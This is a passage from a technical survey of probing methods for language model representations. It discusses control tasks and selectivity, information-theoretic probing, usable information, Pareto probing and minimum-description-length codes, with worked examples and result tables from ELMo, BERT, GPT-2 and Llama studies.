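$$S = A_{\text{linguistic}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

A selective probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

The control-task ceiling makes selectivity hard to compare between corpora. A probe can often label a new word from its ending or context on the real task, but it has to guess on the control task, so new words raise selectivity even for a probe that memorises perfectly. Suppose a probe scores 95% on the real task and the most common label covers 30% of tokens. At the out-of-vocabulary rate of 9.1% given earlier for an English treebank, the control ceiling is 93.6%, so selectivity is at least 1.4 points. At the Finnish rate of 23.7%, the ceiling is 83.4% and selectivity is at least 11.6 points. Anyone comparing selectivity across languages should report the ceiling as well.

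### How the control differs from the lookup table

The local majority baseline measures how accurate memorising words can be on the real task. Control accuracy measures how well a particular probe can memorise words from a particular representation. Each word has only one label in a control task, so a lookup table achieves the highest possible accuracy. On the real task, it mislabels some occurrences of every word that has more than one tag.

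In the earlier example with 100 test tokens, the lookup table got 86 right on the real task. Suppose a probe gets 88 right on the real task and only 55 on the control task. Its low control score suggests that it cannot store an arbitrary label for each word, but nearly all its accuracy on the real task may still come from word identity. Real tags are not arbitrary, and if the vectors of nouns lie close together, the probe can learn a single region for all of them without storing a label for each noun. This possibility is visible when we compare the probe's 88 with the lookup table's 86, but not from the control score.

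### Linear and multilayer probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers on top of character-based word vectors. Their version was trained on 5.5 billion words. They trained probes on ELMo's first LSTM layer, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. Any hidden layers in the probes had 1,000 units by default. The table gives accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

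| Probe | Setting | Tagging | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers | dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear | narrow | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
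| One hidden layer | narrow | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | narrow | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

At the default settings, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on tagging and 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain in tagging may come from the probe's greater expressivity rather than from non-linear grammatical information in ELMo.

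The linear probe also memorises a great deal, since it gets 71.2% of arbitrary labels right with 45 to choose from. For each label, a linear probe on vectors of $d$ numbers has $d+1$ unknowns, which are $d$ weights and a constant. If $d+1$ words each have one fixed vector, and the vectors are in general position, the equations $w \cdot h_i + b = y_i$ have a solution for any choice of the $y_i$. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so if they did not vary with context, a linear probe could fit arbitrary labels for 1,025 words. Those could include the thousand most common words, which make up well over half of ordinary English text.

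The one-hidden-layer probe scores 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task. Because the tasks differ, the real-task score can't be split into 92.8 points of memorisation and 4.5 points of grammar. Memorising each word's most common tag gives only about 92% accuracy on the real task on the Penn Treebank, as the local baseline shows, so a score of 97.3% requires something more, most likely context. The control score does show that this probe can learn many arbitrary associations, which might include associations between tags and combinations of words.

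The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten of each and compared their errors by hand. The multilayer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", where the treebank counts "rental" as an adjective. But they often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that a multilayer probe separately picks up signs that a word is a name and signs that it is plural, then combines them. If so, the probe is making a distinction that ELMo may not make.

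### How to make a probe memorise less

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting a probe, and narrowing it worked best for tagging. They reduced a multilayer probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten and made the linear probe compress its input to ten numbers. As the last rows of the table show, narrowing lowered tagging accuracy by at most 0.2 points and raised the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe from 4.5 to 16.6.

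The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. The narrow linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer of ten units both have about 10,700 weights, but the hidden-layer probe scores 16.6 points higher on the control task. (In one place the paper gives 45 hidden units, which would give the probe about as many weights as the full linear probe. The full linear probe still scores 9.4 points lower on the control task.) The non-linearity evidently helps a probe memorise, even without extra weights.

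Training on fewer sentences also made tagging probes more selective, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to learn a separate label for each word. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, increased selectivity at some strengths, particularly for the syntactic task described below. However, only a narrow range of settings for each method gave both high accuracy and high selectivity, and experimenters cannot find that range without running a control task.

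Dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not reliably make probes more selective. It sets a random share of the numbers in the probe to zero at each training step, which makes a network less likely to fit accidents of its training examples. With 40% dropout, the linear probe became more selective, but both multilayer tagging probes became slightly less so. This is probably because dropout reduces the gap between training and test accuracy, and a control task need not produce such a gap on familiar words. A memorised label is still correct when the same word appears in the test set. Stopping training early made little difference to selectivity in tagging.

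Early stopping can also make a control score look too low. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used a multilayer probe to predict 17 part-of-speech tags from the transformer RoBERTa's representations. The probe reached 96% on the real tags and 63% on the control, and they judged its selectivity of 33 points to be in line with accepted probes. But they trained on the control task for only as many steps as the real task had needed. If arbitrary labels take longer to learn than real ones, more training would have raised the 63% and lowered the selectivity. It is fairer to train each probe until its own score stops improving.

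### Syntactic heads and negative selectivity

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a syntactic task, in which the probe has to find each word's head. A random label cannot be a fixed position, because sentences differ in length, so they randomly assign each word type one of three rules, which attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It scores each possible head by multiplying the two words' vectors with a weight matrix between them.

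| Probe | Setting | Heads | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer | weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Two hidden layers | 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

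(The paper's running text gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity without regularisation, but that figure belongs to the dropout setting.)

Multilayer probes are more accurate here, by three to five points at the default settings. The restricted probe with two hidden layers still beats the best bilinear probe, but by less than two points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract all of ELMo's information about syntactic trees, and that a multilayer probe is sometimes justified if the experimenter also restricts it. The selectivity figures are not directly comparable with those for tagging. This control task requires a probe to tell apart only three rules, compared with 45 labels in the tagging control, so it is easier and selectivity tends to be lower.

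One probe has negative selectivity because the random labels were easier to learn than the real ones. A word's form completely determines its control label, while its head depends on the rest of the sentence. The negative score therefore doesn't show that the vectors contain nothing about syntax.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found the same effect on a larger scale. They measured selectivity for 12 properties at 19 points during the training of two small open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Selectivity stayed negative for two of these properties, a word's distance from its head and its depth in the syntactic tree. It rose above 1 for some numerical properties, which would be impossible if it were a difference between two accuracies. They scored these probes with $R^2$, the share of variance that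 the predictions explain, which is negative when a probe does worse than always predicting the average. If $R^2$ is 0.9 on the real values and −0.3 on the random ones, selectivity is 1.2, which exceeds 1 only because the control probe's $R^2$ is negative.

### Layers with high accuracy and layers with high selectivity

Earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They also included an untrained encoder, an LSTM with random weights that takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The control accuracies in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

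| Representation | Linear: tagging | Control | Selectivity | One hidden layer: tagging | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Probes on the first layer are 0.6 points more accurate, but probes on the second are 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, and a probe can read it more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

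ELMo's second layer gives only 0.3 points higher accuracy than an untrained encoder, and slightly lower accuracy with the multilayer probe. But probes can memorise words much more easily from the untrained encoder. Since a probe on the second layer reaches similar accuracy with less access to word identity, it probably relies on something ELMo learned. This agrees with Zhang and Bowman's finding that untrained encoders preserve neighbouring words better than trained ones.

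Higher selectivity does not prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better. A layer could pass on all the grammatical information it receives but discard some information about word identity. Its control accuracy would fall and its selectivity would rise, although it would represent parts of speech no better than the layer below. The second layer is also not always more selective. The paper describes it as more selective for all probes and both tasks, but for finding heads with a bilinear probe, selectivity is 6.7 points for the first layer and 6.2 for the second. The first layer is also 5.2 points more accurate on that task.

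### Selectivity by layer in current models

Li and Subramani make the same comparison for inflection in newer models. Their linear probes are regressions with a penalty on large weights. The table shows English results at five depths of Llama-3-8B and of BERT Base, an older and much smaller transformer. Control accuracy is again calculated from the other two figures.

| Depth | Llama: inflection | Control | Selectivity | BERT: inflection | Control | Selectivity |
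|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 | 87.1 | 4.1 | 93.4 | 58.6 | 34.8 |
| 25% | 97.1 | 45.5 | 51.6 | 97.1 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| 50% | 97.4 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 97.7 | 42.1 | 55.6 |
| 75% | 97.6 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 96.6 | 37.0 | 59.6 |
| 100% | 96.2 | 46.5 | 49.7 | 95.1 | 34.2 | 60.9 |

The accuracies support Li and Subramani's conclusion that inflection remains linearly readable throughout the network. The jump in Llama's selectivity between the bottom layer and a quarter of the way up is harder to interpret. Accuracy rises by 5.9 points while control accuracy falls by 41.6, so nearly all of the change in selectivity comes from the probe memorising words less well. In BERT, much as in ELMo, accuracy falls from the middle layer to the last, by 2.6 points, while selectivity rises by 5.3.

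The bottom layers also show why selectivity is a poor way to compare models. The two models' accuracies there differ by about two points, but their selectivity differs by more than 30. Vector length probably explains much of this gap. A BERT Base vector has 768 numbers and a Llama vector has 4,096, so by the algebra above a linear probe on Llama can store arbitrary labels for several times as many words. The other models mostly fit this pattern. Selectivity at the bottom layer is 34.7 points in GPT-2 Small (768 numbers per vector), 19.9 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (1,536) and 1.7 in Pythia-6.9B (4,096). Differences in how the models split words into pieces may also contribute.

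Linear probes were usually more selective than multilayer probes with 64 hidden units, in line with the ELMo results. One exception was a quarter of the way up Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the multilayer probe had a selectivity of 58.8 points and the linear probe 48.3. Evidently, a small hidden layer can restrict a probe more than linearity does when the vectors have many dimensions.

Li and Subramani also probed for the lexeme, the dictionary word behind a form, so "walk" and "walked" have the same label. In Llama, accuracy fell from 86.4% in the bottom layer to 74.9% in the top layer, while selectivity stayed between about zero and 15 points. They infer that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. A simpler explanation is that the control is almost the same task as the real one. Because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, both tasks require the probe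 to identify the word form and output the label learned for it.

The Chinese results support this explanation. Chinese words hardly inflect, so almost every form is a separate lexeme. The linear probes' selectivity for lexemes was within 0.3 points of zero in every Chinese result the study reports, although their accuracy ranged from 67 to 98%. The probes identified the words, so zero selectivity here cannot mean that the vectors lack information about word identity. A control task is informative only when the property differs from word identity.

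Selectivity is more useful for tracking one model through training, since the vector length, labels and probe stay the same. Li and Subramani probed OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B at several stages of training. For lexemes, accuracy fell during training while selectivity gradually rose. For inflection, both measures neared their final values early. Apparently, the models learned inflection early, and individual words became harder to read from their vectors as training continued.

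### Does control accuracy measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that, by construction, only the probe can learn a control task. Li and colleagues objected that if this were true, a probe should do equally well on the control task whatever vectors it receives. They tested this on GPT-2 and a copy with random weights, using a logistic regression probe, a multilayer probe and prompting, which has no separate classifier. For prompting, they placed 200 artificial tokens before the sentence and trained only their vectors, so that GPT-2 would produce the right tag as its next token. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

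| Method | Trained GPT-2: tagging | Control | Random GPT-2: tagging | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

When Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2 to random weights, control accuracy fell by 13 points for the logistic regression, 24 for the multilayer probe and 67 for prompting. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's results point to the same conclusion, although their untrained encoder made memorising easier, perhaps because it received trained word vectors. The difference may also arise because Li and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data, which may not be enough to learn from random vectors.

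The objection matters because the two checks on a probe's own learning rank prompting differently. On trained GPT-2, prompting has the lowest selectivity, 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the multilayer probe and 40.8 for the logistic regression. On random GPT-2, prompting barely beats the global majority baseline of 12.58%, so it seems to learn the least by itself. Li and colleagues trust the second result and consider prompting the better probe.

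Their experiment refutes the idea that control accuracy depends only on the probe, but it does not rule out memorisation by prompting. Prompting works through the network, so randomising the weights disables the method along with the model's knowledge. On the trained model, prompting learned three quarters of a set of labels that GPT-2 cannot have known. A high score on real labels could therefore include some memorisation, whether the trained prefix or the network stores the labels. To judge a score on a trained model, an experimenter needs to know how well the method memorises on that same model.

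Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their skill and their materials. On that view, control scores can rank probes on one representation, but a difference between representations needs a separate explanation, such as how easily a probe can read word identity. Hewitt later called subtracting control accuracy "a bit of a kludge". He still holds that the experiment showed how an expressive probe can mislead a researcher, and that simple probes largely avoid the problem. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed using "control functions" to compare probes, which alter the vectors and leave the labels alone. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found the control-task and control-function criteria nearly equivalent when both use cross-entropy.

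### When memorising words is not the danger

Giving each word a random label tests whether a probe can memorize the labels of individual words, but some experiments rule out this shortcut by design. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used linear probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. None of their test words appear in the probe's training data, so a probe could do no better than guessing on a control task, and they left the control out.

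That reasoning holds for whole words, but a new word can still share its last piece with a word in the training set. A probe for the letter "g" could learn that the piece "ing" means at least one "g". One of their three settings prevents this because the probe predicts the count for a single piece and is tested on pieces it wasn't trained on.

Other experiments need a control for a different shortcut, the vector's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict, from a vector taken from a model's written-out reasoning, whether copying that vector into another run will recover the correct answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position.

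The study therefore uses two controls. One gives all vectors at the same position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recognise positions. The other shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, so a probe can still learn that early positions succeed more often, but not which vectors at a given position succeed. Probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

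The second control could also be useful for words. An experimenter could shuffle the real tags among the tokens of each word type, so that "run" would still be a verb as often as before, but in random places. At best, a probe could then score about as well as the lookup table on familiar words. Its score would show how much of the information in the lookup table that probe can learn from the vectors. Neither the local baseline nor Hewitt and Liang's control measures this.

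Properties of whole sentences are a harder case. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to sentences. Words recur in the test data, but whole sentences rarely do, so a probe gains nothing there from having memorised a random label for each training sentence. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) adapts the idea by shuffling the labels across questions, and divides the gain by the control accuracy:

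$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}}{A_{\text{control}}}$$

A probe trained on shuffled labels can do little better than guess on new questions, as in the emotion study by Bollepally and colleagues. Selectivity measured against shuffled labels is therefore the gain over guessing, and it barely reflects how much the probe can memorise.

The division also makes the result depend on the number of labels. The study gives values above 0.5 as an example of high selectivity. If the labels are equally common and the control score equals chance, a probe needs 75% accuracy to reach 0.5 with two labels, but only 15% with ten. A text-only classifier trained on the same labels is a more direct test of whether surface cues explain a sentence probe's score.

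## Information present versus information easy to extract

Control tasks depend on a distinction between what a representation contains and what a probe learns. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected this distinction in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that if probing measures information, a probe that learns the task well is an accurate instrument, and theory already determines what result it should give.

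### Mutual information

The entropy of a label measures how uncertain we are about it before we see any evidence:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

Two equally common labels have an entropy of one bit and four have two bits. If some labels are more common than others, the entropy is lower. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who sees the representation $R$ and makes the best possible use of it. Mutual information is the difference:

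$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

In the English treebank that Pimentel and colleagues used, the part-of-speech tag has an entropy of 3.61 bits. The information that vectors contain about the tag can therefore range from zero, if they are unrelated to it, to 3.61 bits, if they fully determine it.

Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because it depends on the true probabilities $p$ of the labels. A probe with probabilities $q$ provides an estimate. Its average cross-entropy on new text is

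$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Sampling error aside, a probe can therefore underestimate the information in a representation but not overestimate it. The best probe on multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits for English, so the vectors contain at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits.

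### The argument that the answer is trivial

The argument has three premises.

1. Probing for a property means estimating the mutual information between the property and the representation.

2. Processing cannot add information about a label. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$ for any function $f$. A model computes its vectors from the sentence $S$, so they contain at most as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

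3. The model gives different sentences different vectors. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work out the sentence from the vectors. This is also processing, so the sentence contains at most as much information as the vectors.

The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, so "Does the model encode syntax?" has the same answer for every model that gives different sentences different vectors, including one with random weights. The best probe is the most accurate one, since it gives the tightest estimate of that information. Pimentel and colleagues also saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising words, because people who know a language have memorised its words too.

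They assumed the third premise, reasoning that sentences are countable while the space of vectors is continuous, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the design of most current language models. Under mild conditions, two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one, both before and after training. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts had the same vector. The proof does not cover quantisation, which rounds numbers to a limited set of values, or models in which two vocabulary items have identical embeddings.

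Decoder-only models also change the conclusion for single words, because a word's vector depends only on the text up to that word. The vector therefore contains as much information as that text, but no more. "Love" has the same vector at the start of "love is blind" as at the start of "love your neighbour", so a probe cannot use it to distinguish the noun from the verb.

A representation can contain information that is hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt by trying vocabulary items at each position until one reproduces the observed vector, which requires the vectors at all positions. The last vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave recovering the prompt from it efficiently to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats computation as the remaining difficulty, since only one input could have produced each set of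 vectors. Most replies to Pimentel and colleagues therefore accept the mathematics and reject the first premise, that probing should measure mutual information.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline. A control task changes the labels, whereas their control function $c$ changes the representation. They used functions that remove context by identifying the word behind a vector and replacing the vector with one that depends only on the word. The gain is the information lost in this step:

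$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

They measured it for multilingual BERT in 11 languages, with static fastText vectors as the main control. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer perceptrons with different settings and kept the best. The table gives the remaining uncertainty, in bits, for four of the languages.

| Language | Part of speech: BERT | fastText | Gain | Dependency labels: BERT | fastText | Gain |
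|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the 11 languages, by at most 9% of the label's entropy, and on dependency labels in all 11, by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple word-level baseline.

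Those percentages make the gains look small because they are shares of the total entropy, and the word alone removes most of that entropy. On English dependency labels, fastText leaves 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains with fastText.

The negative gains are more difficult for the argument, because a control function can only discard information, so the true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes could not learn to use BERT's vectors fully from limited examples. If so, even the strongest probes were partly measuring how easy the information is to extract. A perfect probe would avoid this, but its gain would equal the information that a sentence adds to a word, which is a property of the language and does not depend on the model being probed. Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending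 that researchers find a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

### Do control tasks and control functions coincide?

Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rewrote a probe's cross-entropy as

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A low value can come from informative vectors or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. They concluded that Hewitt and Liang were right to distinguish these two causes. However, if the aim is to estimate $I(T;R)$, the equation gives no reason to prefer a weak probe, since a closer fit brings the estimate nearer to the true value.

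They then compared the two kinds of control. Subtracting the cross-entropy on the real task from that on the control gives $I(T;R)$ minus an error. For both kinds, the error is a difference between two divergences, plus a constant for control tasks. They showed that with perfectly random controls, the two errors differ only by terms that do not depend on the representation.

This proof assumes that control labels are independent of the vectors. In Hewitt and Liang's tasks they are not, because the vector identifies the word and the word determines the label.

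The experiments also support the claim less strongly than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They trained probes with over 10,000 settings on multilingual BERT and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They called this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. With correlations this low, selectivity and gain would often pick different probes. The two criteria nearly coincide in idealised formulas, but researchers should not count on this in practice.

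### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a definition that takes ease of extraction into account. They give the example of encrypted messages. With unlimited computing power, an encrypted message reveals as much about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, but to a reader without the key it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a class $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

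$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$$

The first quantity is the lowest cross-entropy any predictor in $\mathcal V$ can reach. The second, the usable information, is the improvement over the best predictor in $\mathcal V$ that does not see the representation. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, it equals mutual information.

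In the earlier example, a label applies when exactly one of two numbers is positive. If each number is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the mutual information is one bit, but a linear probe can do no better than assign probability one half to each answer, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer also computes the product of the two numbers, which is $-1$ exactly when the label applies, the mutual information is still one bit, but the usable information rises to one bit. Processing can therefore create usable information, so it makes sense to compare layers by this measure.

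Every measurement of usable information depends on the chosen class of probes. A linear probe's cross-entropy shows only what linear probes can extract, so a researcher who wants to claim more has to justify the choice of class. Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved that for simple classes the estimation error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) extends the idea to comparing two representations, where the class limits how complex a mapping between them can be.

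In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) propose choosing the class of probes so that an affine change of coordinates (a linear map plus a shift) does not affect whether a probe finds a property. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, if two models give the same output scores for every input, their final-layer vectors differ only by such a change. If the class must also be a finite-dimensional linear space, the only options are polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as degree 1.

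A full degree-2 probe on a 4,096-number vector would have about 8.4 million coefficients per label, so Lee and Kondor used a smaller version that multiplies two linear scores and adds a linear term. This kind of probe solves the example with two numbers. It also beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 AUC points on a task about agreement between tokens in Pythia models of several sizes. The proof covers only the last layer, and its requirement of a linear space excludes multilayer perceptrons, even though changing coordinates does not affect what they can compute. The proof therefore gives a reason to try degree 2 after degree 1, but little reason to rule out other probes.

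### Accuracy against complexity

A researcher can also vary the probe's complexity instead of fixing one class of probes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough on its own as a criterion. Using only accuracy leads back to the trivial answer, and using only simplicity favours representations that just identify the word, because a very simple probe can use little else. When they limited the size of a linear probe's weights severely enough, these word-identity representations beat BERT's in all five languages tested.

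"Pareto Probing" (Pimentel et al., 2020) plots accuracy against complexity for many probes and keeps those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and accuracies of 70%, 80% and 78%. The third is dropped because the second is both simpler and more accurate. The first two form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the representation in one number, though the paper recommends showing the curve as well.

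One measure of a probe's complexity is the accuracy it reaches on its own training data after the labels are shuffled among the tokens. This resembles a control task, except that the same word can get different labels in different places, and the score comes from training data instead of test data.

For part of speech, the static vectors had the better frontiers. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and word-identity vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT for linear probes of any complexity. BERT generally did better than the static vectors when the probe had to find every word's head in a sentence. In English, the hypervolume for this task was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for word-identity vectors. BERT scored slightly lower than fastText only in Marathi, which had fewer than 3,000 training tokens, at 0.25 against 0.27. A large part of BERT's apparent weakness in syntax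 therefore came from the choice of task.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort a probe needs. It imagines a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If both had the trained probe, a label to which it gives probability $p$ would take $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label with probability one half would take one bit and a label with probability one quarter would take two. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to supply it.

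The online code pays this cost indirectly. Both sides agree on a probe design, a random seed and a training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels with a uniform code, which treats all $K$ labels as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain:

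$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $x$ stands for the representations, $y$ for their labels, $t_i$ for the number of labels sent after block $i$ of $S$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on those labels.

Suppose there are 16 tokens and four labels, which occur 8, 4, 2 and 2 times. The reference code assumes that the receiver knows these frequencies and the sender ignores the vectors. It needs 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits for each occurrence of the respective labels, or 28 bits in total. The table applies the online code to two representations and lists the probability that the current probe gives to each correct label.

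| Tokens | First representation: probability | Bits | Second representation: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1/4 (uniform code) | 8 | 1/4 (uniform code) | 8 |
| 5–8 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/4 | 8 |
| 9–16 | 0.84 | 2 | 1/2 | 8 |
| Total | | 14 | | 24 |

The code for the first representation is half the reference length, while the code for the second is only four bits shorter than the reference. Probes trained on all 16 tokens might still be equally accurate on new text. The first representation's code is shorter because its probe needed fewer examples to learn. Zhang and Bowman's experiments with 1% and 10% of the labels tested this at two points on the learning curve, whereas the online code adds up the results over the whole curve.

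Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. Pimentel and colleagues object in *Pareto Probing* that the result depends on which weights the experimenter treats as likely in advance. The online code needs no such assumption, although its length still depends on the probe design and the block sizes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the variational and online codes as the two standard ways to compute code lengths for deep networks.

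To compare description length with accuracy, Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for the real part-of-speech task first and the control task second.

| Representation | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
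| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels take 75% more bits to encode with the online code. On the upper layers, the accuracies differ by 6 to 8 points, while the random labels take five to six times as many bits. Accuracy and code length measure different things, which seems a fairer description than Voita and Titov's claim that accuracy is wrong about layer 0. With 950,000 labelled tokens, a probe can predict the random labels better because each word always has the same one, but the code length shows that it needs more examples to learn them.

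Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs on layer 0, the code was always shorter for real tags than for random ones, while accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight. Across five random seeds, layer 1 sometimes had higher accuracy than layer 2 and sometimes lower, but its code was always shorter.

It does not make the untrained baseline unnecessary. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. On part of speech, the online code took 462 kilobits for layer 0, 294 for the random first layer and 192 for the trained one. Random mixing of context therefore achieved 62% of the saving that the trained layer did. On labels for phrases, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, the lengths were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kilobits, and random mixing achieved only 12%. (With the variational code the second share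 is much larger, 53%, so the two codes do not always agree.)

The choice of reference code matters when labels are skewed. Voita and Titov report compression relative to the uniform code. For coreference, which has two labels, the trained first layer shortens the code by a factor of 4.0. In Li and colleagues' test data, drawn from the same corpus, the more common label accounts for 78% of cases. If the training labels are equally skewed, a code based on label frequencies takes about 157 kilobits, compared with 208 for the uniform code, and the compression factor falls to about 3.1.

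### What a representation adds to a baseline

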